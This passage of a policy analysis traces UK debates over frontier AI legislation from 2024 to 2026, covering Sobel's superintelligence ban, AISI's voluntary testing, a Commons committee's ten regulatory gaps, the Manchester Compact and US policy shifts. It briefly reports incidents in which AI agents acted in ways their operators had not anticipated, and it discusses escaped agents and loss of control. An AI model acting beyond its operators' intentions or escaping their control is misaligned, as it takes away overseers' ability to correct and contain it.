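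The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Backbenchers' bills get very little parliamentary time and rarely become law, so Sobel's had little chance of passing without government support. The Commons set the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November.

Sobel's bill would ban superintelligent systems, which nobody had yet built, whereas Labour's manifesto had promised duties on companies that already sold powerful models. To enforce the ban, officials would have to identify a superintelligent system before it was built, probably from the computing power a company planned to use and the abilities of its earlier models. They could get that information only through the monitoring powers, so those powers might matter more in practice than the ban itself.

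The ban would also have changed little at first, because most of the companies that might build such a system are based abroad. Its supporters' answer, set out in a guest commentary published by RUSI, was that the UK should ban superintelligence at home and then persuade other states to join. They argued that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control.

That may be true, but a government could agree and still refuse to stop if it suspected a rival of continuing in secret. A treaty would need some way for countries to check on each other.

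### Narayan's copyright argument

Ministers had not ruled out all legislation. On the day Sobel introduced his bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. On 23 September Narayan denied sending his Cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the week before, and referred Byrne to an article he had written for The Times.

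In public, Narayan emphasised defence. Ahmed (2026) interviewed him for *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* around the time of Labour's annual conference. At the conference, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to develop a global code.

At the conference, Narayan claimed that the UK had already in effect banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual design. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

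John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model in the UK on material it owns or has a licence to use. The obstacle is that licences for the enormous quantities of text involved are expensive and difficult to get. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains without permission, but the developer is unlikely to be committing a crime.

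Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the closest the British courts had come to testing the question. Getty alleged that Stability had copied its pictures to train an image generator. Getty dropped that part of its case because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

The Getty case shows why copyright is a poor substitute for a safety law. If a company trains its model in California, British copyright restrictions on training do not apply, even if it sells the model in Britain. A company that paid for every licence could also legally build a dangerous model in Britain.

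Ministers had also spent much of the previous two years trying to use their copyright proposals and the Action Plan to weaken both obstacles Narayan relied on. If those policies had succeeded, neither obstacle would have been much of a ban.

### The measures of 12 October

Two weeks later Narayan was more open to legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said at Imperial College London on 12 October, in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He did not say what would make a law necessary. The same day, Narayan (2026) set out the government's measures in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to MPs:

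- The government would expand its use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, building on the two pilots, which had covered 18 departments.
- Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents caused serious harm. They would work with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the culture department.
- Ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI-driven attacks and loss of control, including a way to identify and report near misses.
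- The government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help to verify companies' claims about their AI systems.

The first measure was the most concrete, since the pilots had already produced results. The others were mostly promises to plan, consider or explore. Woollacott (2026) asked in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* whether the pledges went far enough.

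The four measures were a sensible response to attacks on British organisations. If AI makes hacking easier, a hospital needs better defences whoever built the model, and no law on American companies would remove that need. The work on hardware might also help with checking compliance with a treaty. But none of the measures required a developer to do anything before releasing a model.

Narayan instead asked the developers to act responsibly, telling them in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The companies had made a similar promise at Seoul in 2024. But in his statement to MPs, he said the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. He offered AISI as the solution, though it also depends on the companies' consent.

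He had opened the speech with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison also works against him, because the inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce and AISI has no equivalent.

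### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed case for new powers in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. Seven of its 11 members were Labour MPs, so ministers could not easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack. The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and made recommendations on each.

| Gap identified by the committee | What Labour had proposed by the end of 2024 |
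|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds | Companies would set their own thresholds, as agreed in Seoul |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | Kyle told peers there would be "a compulsion", then told MPs the voluntary code would not change |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Kyle suggested independent oversight of tests while in opposition |
| Too little control over training, containment and use inside the company | Kyle suggested a duty to report plans for very capable models while in opposition |
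| No evidence of safety required before release | Companies would publish safety frameworks, as agreed in Seoul |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents | Not one of the bill's two main provisions |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Kyle did not mention one when a peer asked him |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | Not one of the bill's two main provisions |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Not one of the bill's two main provisions |
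| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Not one of the bill's two main provisions |

The committee wanted far more than Labour had promised. Kyle's plan to give the voluntary code legal force and make AISI an arm's-length body would have filled, at most, the second gap and parts of a few others. The power to halt deployment was the largest addition, because it would let the government act on a bad test result without the company's agreement.

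Events since 2024 explain much of the difference. The fourth gap covers models that a company uses internally before customers see them. That gap mattered less when companies treated AI mainly as a product. By late 2026 they were using unreleased models to help build the next ones, so a dangerous model could do harm without ever reaching the point at which Kyle's tests would have applied. The July attack on Hugging Face falls under the fourth and sixth gaps.

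The eighth gap is mainly about open-weight models. The committee noted that Chinese companies were releasing more of these models, which would probably spread through the economy because of their low price. Since a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, any check has to happen before release. A British law could require this check from a developer with business in the UK, but not easily from a company that only posts the model online from China.

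Filling the ten gaps would take more than one kind of law. The committee thought five approaches might be necessary:

- targeted legislation on known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are violated
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- an international convention

The duty to prevent harm would have the widest effect. Because it is general, it would still apply when models developed new abilities, whereas a list of tests could go out of date. But companies would find it harder to know whether they were complying, and courts or regulators would have to decide how much prevention was enough. That is probably why the committee put the definition of acceptable harm first in its list of gaps.

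The committee's programme is too large for a single bill, and a narrow proposal had already stalled after ministers added copyright to it. The MPs seem to have recognised this, since they asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together and did not insist on a single Act.

They also argued that regulation would help the economy. Using estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the committee calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure is the top of a range and estimates the effect of AI, not of a law. The committee said people would not adopt AI widely enough unless they trusted it. Ministers had used the same argument to justify renaming the institute and funding alignment research.

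The committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that its access to talent and voluntary cooperation with companies "must be protected and strengthened". This is a good reason for a separate body to hold any power to punish companies. AISI's scientists depend on companies being open with them, and a company would be more guarded if the same people could fine it. The government might also find it harder to recruit researchers for a job that was largely enforcement.

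### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees. AISI's directors had warned him the day before that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI tools, though the investigation was still under way.

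Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office published four "guardrails" as a basis for the negotiations:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
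- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham added some detail in the hearing, which Byrne (2026) transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, for example. That could reveal much more than a test shortly before release, because the experts could also see how companies used their models internally. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

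Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed many of his own committee's. The two sets are similar on control, incident reporting and independent checks. But Byrne's committee had proposed legal powers, while Burnham was describing what he hoped other countries and the companies would accept. Burnham's office said he had "asked" the companies to be transparent and was "offering" them AISI's help with evaluations.

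Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would cooperate. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading ones, including Anthropic. Some people in the industry had told him that intervention was needed. This support was useful, but a company that wants intervention may still dislike the particular rules governments choose.

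Even a successful compact would not end the argument over a British law. The G20 cannot legislate for its members, and an international agreement binds companies in the UK only if Parliament gives it legal force. Without the kind of law that Burnham's government was declining to introduce, the compact's promise of independent checks would be as voluntary as the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul.

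### Reynolds rejects a testing duty

Six days later Reynolds told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Starmer's ministers had worked on such a duty before the plan lapsed. Reynolds feared that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it legislated, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). He also said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that much of the AI race was about competition between the United States and China.

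In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) quoted him as saying it was "not as easy" as that. But Byrne's committee had written that no single approach was sufficient, and had not claimed that a law would remove the risks.

The objection that Britain might lose access to models is serious, since the government was relying on frontier AI to strengthen its cyber defences. Every new duty gives a company some reason to delay a British launch or avoid the country, but the strength of that reason depends on the duty. A confidential test lasting a few weeks is a small burden, and the leading companies already accept one in most cases. A power to halt deployment, together with wider liability, could burden them far more. Reynolds's objection is therefore stronger against the committee's full programme than against the testing duty he was rejecting.

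Britain had also lost access without passing any law, first under the US order in June and again when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The EU's experience offers Reynolds some support, since the EU has an AI law and its cyber security agency began testing Mythos 5 months after AISI did. But AISI had worked with Anthropic for much longer, so the EU's law may not have been the reason its agency started later.

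IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) described Reynolds as opposing unilateral restrictions. Parliament can pass a law by itself, so his claim about single countries must mean that such a law would not work. This is largely true of a ban on superintelligence, because a system built elsewhere could still threaten Britain. It is also true of open-weight models, which Narayan said made it impossible to be "an isolated island".

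A testing duty has the more modest aim of letting the British government learn what a model can do before British customers start using it. The UK could achieve that for many models without a treaty. In June, the United States had shown that one country could control access to a frontier model, though it had the advantage that the developer was based there.

Reynolds said that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. By that comparison, Britain's existing position was bad, because the leading companies were selling their models there and it had no law specifically on frontier AI.

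Officials feared that creating a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Constantin. In October, Taylor (2026) had described the institute in *The UK's AI Security Institute* as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder.

Keeping the regulator separate would reduce this risk but could not remove it. If AISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be absurd to hide the result from the regulator, and a company would know this when deciding how much to show AISI. But a legal duty would give the company less choice about whether to take part. Parliament would give up some openness from willing companies to get a minimum level of access to unwilling ones. This looks more attractive after September, when AISI found that it could do nothing about a refusal.

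### What Parliament could do alone

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is his strongest point about finished products, because any company that wants British customers has to obey British law. It does not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use or releases only abroad.

But these companies do more in the UK than sell their products. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Anthropic has a British business. Parliament could protect employees in Britain who report dangers, require companies with operations here to report serious incidents, and make it easier for British victims to claim compensation. These measures correspond to three of the committee's ten gaps, and none would require a company to hand over a model before release. Britain would be less likely to lose access to models with them than with a power to block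 a launch, though companies might move sensitive work elsewhere to avoid the new rules.

Supporters of a law also hoped that other countries would follow. The committee was gathering evidence on a global convention, while the RUSI commentary called for Britain to start with a ban at home. In the week before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. A British law could give other governments a working example, and Burnham would find it easier to ask them for independent checks if Britain required such checks itself. But if companies responded by launching their models later in Britain, other governments might be put off.

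The committee is right that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing, but it had produced a great deal. AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and its December tests of OpenAI's newest models were among the most informative it had published. A statute would not guarantee access either, because a US order could still prevent it.

The nearest opportunity to change the law was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. It would make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious attacks within 24 hours, and extend the rules to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. The reports would come mainly from victims of attacks. Peers could propose that AI developers also report escaped agents and near misses, but a duty to submit frontier models for testing would be harder to fit within the bill's subject.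 The amendment that Burnham's office announced on 30 November was more limited than either, and would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services.

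## Why the UK moved with the United States

The bill first slipped in 2024 because parliamentary time was limited and the government wanted growth. Fear of upsetting the Trump administration probably added to the delay in early 2025. The copyright dispute and changes of minister then took up the time in which a narrow bill might have passed. Dependence on American models became a strong reason for delay only in 2026. In December of that year, Jonathan Reynolds rejected a testing law, saying Britain might lose access to those models if it passed one.

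### The change of policy in Washington

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on making AI safe and trustworthy after taking office in January 2025. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that the director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned in February, leaving the institute's future uncertain. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025), published days before the Paris summit, described the new American approach as "comparatively brakes-off" and asked whether the UK and the EU could lead on AI safety.

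On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", he complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI would be the industry's main contact in the US government, help companies develop voluntary standards, and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine rival countries' AI systems for back doors and foreign influence.

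Lutnick also told CAISI, AISI's closest foreign partner, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That could easily have included Peter Kyle's bill.

US policy changed again in June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most powerful models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Scientific American, 2026). Officials use classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether the order covers it. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and makes the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because outsiders cannot catch mistakes.

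The administration finished its testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but had still not published it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). The framework is voluntary. On 29 September the White House announced another order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles reported that JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026)).

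By late 2026 the US government was asking for early access to new models without a law to require it, much as the UK had done since 2023. This brought the US closer to the UK's position on testing, after the UK had moved towards the US position on legislation in 2025.

### How the two institutes differed

Kyle renamed the British institute almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American one, so he was not copying Lutnick. He may have expected the American change, since Trump had already revoked Biden's order and Vance, speaking in Paris, had just dismissed talk of AI safety.

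| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| New name announced | June 2025 | February 2025 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Risks emphasised at the renaming | Cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, rival countries' AI | Cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, crime, loss of control |
| Position on regulation | Oppose foreign rules that burden US technology | No such task |
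| Alignment research | Not mentioned in Lutnick's statement | A team of its own and a grant fund of more than £27 million |
| Funding | About $15 million in the 2026 financial year | No separate total published for 2026 |

The two governments made similar choices about voluntary testing and the language of security. They differed most on alignment. Lutnick mentioned neither alignment nor the risk of developers losing control of their own models, though CAISI's staff may still have studied both. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the American change more reassuringly, as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

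CAISI also had little money. Congress gave it $10 million of the $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. The think tank IFP put CAISI's total at about $15 million, including part of a government loan, and estimated that even a limited version of the centre needed $26 million a year. FedScoop (2026) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

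AISI's alignment fund alone was larger than CAISI's annual budget, although companies and charities paid for part of it and the grants may run for several years. If the British government had only wanted to match American policy, it would have had little reason to build up that fund.

### The technology agreement of September 2025

On 18 September 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. They said in the White House's text of the deal, the *Memorandum of Understanding*, that they intended to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to export American and British chips, data centres and models.

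They also wanted CAISI and AISI to work "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes would develop better ways to measure AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced ones and exchange staff. The AI section of the signed text does not include the word "safety", though the nuclear energy section does. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) went further than the signed text, saying the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership.

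The memorandum did not stop the UK from passing a frontier AI law. It was not legally binding and did not commit either government to spending money. But it would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the wider trade deal the two countries had agreed in May, so a dispute about food or taxes could hold up cooperation on AI.

The United States paused the deal within three months, as British officials confirmed on 16 December. The New York Times reported that American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food standards (relayed in ARY News, *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*). An American statement cited the clause that tied the deal to trade (quoted in Xinhua, *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain*, 2025). An unnamed British official called the pause "hardball negotiating" (City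 AM, *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*).

The reported complaints did not include the frontier AI bill. Liz Kendall told MPs on 3 December, about a week before the pause, that she was not planning one overarching AI law, so the pause cannot explain her answer.

*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reported that talks had restarted by February 2026 but the two sides still disagreed about the tax and online safety in October. Technology companies had promised £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, and some of those pledges had since collapsed. In June, Kyle, by then business secretary, proposed a similar partnership with the EU, according to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026).

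The pause need not have stopped the institutes from working together, since they had tested models jointly in 2024 without this agreement.

### The evidence for each explanation

Ministers rarely said on the record why they had delayed the bill, and much of the direct evidence about their motives comes from unnamed sources in press reports.

| Explanation | Best evidence on the record | Evidence from unnamed sources |
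|---|---|---|
| Fear of US retaliation | Vance's warning in Paris; tariff threats over foreign rules | Labour sources said Trump's election had led to a rethink |
| Growth and investment | The AI Opportunities Action Plan; ministers' own case for the new name | A technology executive in 2024 and a Labour source in 2025 |
| Access to American models | Reynolds's interview in December 2026 | Officials feared a new regulator could cost AISI its early access |
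| Domestic causes | Two King's Speeches, the copyright dispute and changes of minister | A government source wanted to use the bill to settle copyright |
| Security as the priority | Statements by Kyle, Ian Hogarth and Kanishka Narayan; AISI's research | None reported |

### Fear of American retaliation

If ministers delayed the bill because they feared retaliation, the delays should have followed American threats. The February 2025 delay fits, because it came soon after Vance's warning in Paris. Kirkwood recounted that the Trump administration also threatened tariffs that month on countries whose taxes or regulations it thought discriminated against American firms. The bill was an obvious target because it would have applied to a handful of mostly American companies.

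One of The Guardian's Labour sources said the bill's future was uncertain because of Trump, and that ministers wanted to keep the UK attractive to AI companies. That motive is mainly a worry about investment, which is narrower than a fear of punishment. The phrase "fears of a backlash" comes from Computing's retelling of the story. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* also relied on The Guardian's sources to explain the delay, so it does not confirm their account.

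On the record, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told MPs that month that "there is no bill at the moment", and a government spokesperson said ministers remained committed to legislation. Neither gave Trump as a reason for the delay.

Ministers largely kept the policies that American officials attacked most, although fear of retaliation should also have made them give way on these. The digital services tax takes 2% of large technology companies' revenue from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. In May 2025 the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet* called it "discriminatory, unjustified", but the chancellor kept it in that autumn's Budget. In August 2026, after Trump had threatened 100% tariffs, the British government said for the first time that it was willing to discuss the tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services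 Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). Ministers also kept the Online Safety Act and planned a social media ban for under-16s.

This does not rule out fear of retaliation as a motive. The bill was much easier to concede than the tax, which raised about £800 million a year. It had no published text and few organised supporters in Parliament, and ministers could drop it without announcing that they had done so.

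The explanation doesn't fit July 2024, when the King's Speech contained no AI bill even though Biden was still president and his executive order on AI safety was in force. The day after Trump's election, Kyle renewed his promise to legislate.

### Growth and American investment

The government's desire for economic growth can explain the first delay, since Kyle commissioned Matt Clifford's plan for AI and the economy days after the King's Speech. In the government's press release on the renaming, Kyle called it part of "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy" (UK government).

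Some of the evidence on investment is weaker. The Guardian wrote that Peter Mandelson, then ambassador to Washington, had "reportedly drafted" proposals to make the UK the main hub for American AI investment. In June 2025 the paper cited Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, who thought the UK was positioning itself between the United States and the EU by avoiding rules that could harm innovation while looking for ways to protect consumers.

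This explanation does not easily account for why ministers kept promising the bill into 2025. If they thought it would frighten investors, they could have dropped it in 2024. They may have hoped to satisfy both voters and companies by promising a law without setting a firm date.

The strategy also brought less investment than ministers wanted. In October 2026 Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a planned AI supercomputer in Essex, unveiled during Trump's visit. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) linked the project's troubles to delays in connecting it to the electricity grid. The trade publication Computing noted in 2025 that British power prices were among the highest in the world. Leaving frontier AI unregulated addressed neither problem. City AM described regulatory uncertainty as one of the biggest drags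 on growth, which is an argument for settling the law.

### Access to American models

AISI relied on voluntary access, which gave ministers a reason to avoid a law that might make companies less willing to provide it. This was probably not the main cause, because ministers would then have opposed compulsory testing from the start. Kyle told peers in November 2024 that testing would be compulsory, when AISI already depended on the same companies.

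The risk became much greater in 2026, because frontier models had become important to the UK's cyber defences and the US government had begun to influence who received them. Under the June order, American agencies see a model before the company shares it with "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists objected that there were no published criteria for choosing those partners. A British institute that wanted early access could not be sure how to qualify.

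Reynolds's argument therefore fits the decision he was defending in December 2026, but it cannot explain the missed dates of 2024 and 2025 and is unrelated to the decision to stop studying bias.

### Domestic causes

The simplest explanation for the law's delay in July 2024 is that Parliament had limited time. Nick Reiners, an outside analyst, suggested this on the record, but no minister has confirmed it.

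Lack of time becomes a weaker excuse the longer the delay lasts. In May 2026 the government found room for 37 bills but chose to leave out AI.

The copyright dispute explains much of the delay after June 2025 but not the postponement in February, when The Guardian still described the safety bill and the copyright proposals as separate.

Changes of minister made the bill easier to drop, since Kyle's successors had not made the original promise. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* argued that Kendall had advanced more of the government's public-interest agenda, while Narayan had become associated with AI growth and adoption. But new ministers could also have revived the promise, and policy under three prime ministers had accepted some case for a law. The reshuffles therefore explain why the bill lost momentum better than they explain why nobody restored it.

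None of these domestic causes explains why Kyle changed the institute's name.

### Security as the real priority

The renaming is easier to explain if ministers really thought security risks mattered most. AISI's later work supports that view. Its cyber tests grew much harder, and it expanded its research on agents and alignment. In *Artificial intelligence update* (7 September 2026), Narayan told MPs about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in which agents had acted in ways their operators had not anticipated. Later that month, Narayan wrote that the "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people.

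However, a concern for security gave the government more reason to make testing compulsory. If models could help people build weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, AISI needed to test them whether or not the companies were willing. The concern for security explains what AISI studied, but not why ministers gave it no legal powers. Ministers could also have expanded the work on crime and weapons without excluding bias.

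Kyle may also have hoped that the new name would protect the institute. In February 2025 the future of its American counterpart was in doubt, and the new US administration itself used the word "security". AISI kept its alignment work, as one would expect if the new name was partly meant to protect it. But Kyle did not give this reason in any of the four official texts, and the institute might have survived just as well under its old name.

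### Closeness to AI companies

Some critics thought ministers were too close to the companies. Kirkwood recorded accusations that Starmer's government had put large technology companies' views first when consulting on policy. The most specific complaint was about Clifford's roles at Anthropic and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

In December 2025 a minister listed Clifford as the prime minister's AI adviser, working one day a week until January 2026 (Murray (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*), but The Stack, a technology news site, reported that he had stepped down during 2025. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America. He said that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

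Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August so that he could stay at ARIA, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use information from ARIA to help the company.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, two days after Chi Onwurah objected to the arrangement. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Onwurah welcomed his decision but said "important questions remain", according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Liam Byrne sent Reynolds six questions in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). Byrne asked how officials had assessed the conflict, whether the government would publish their advice, and whether it would review the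 rules on moving between senior public roles and technology companies.

McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September that Clifford would remain until 6 November so that ARIA could prepare for a successor. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic before then. It would report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest.

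His letter dealt with the practical arrangements better than with the original decision. He described the August safeguards but did not include the assessment behind them. He also did not directly answer Onwurah's question about whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having someone withdraw from decisions.

The concern had some substance, because ARIA and Anthropic were both partners in AISI's Alignment Project. But Clifford's new job is poor evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill. He announced the job more than a year and a half after the government published his plan, which supported more money for AISI. Rishi Sunak, the former Conservative prime minister, also took a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) reviewed the appointment under the rules for former ministers.

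Ministers would have been more willing to legislate by December 2026 if they had followed Anthropic's public position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published principles for AI safety legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, according to White.
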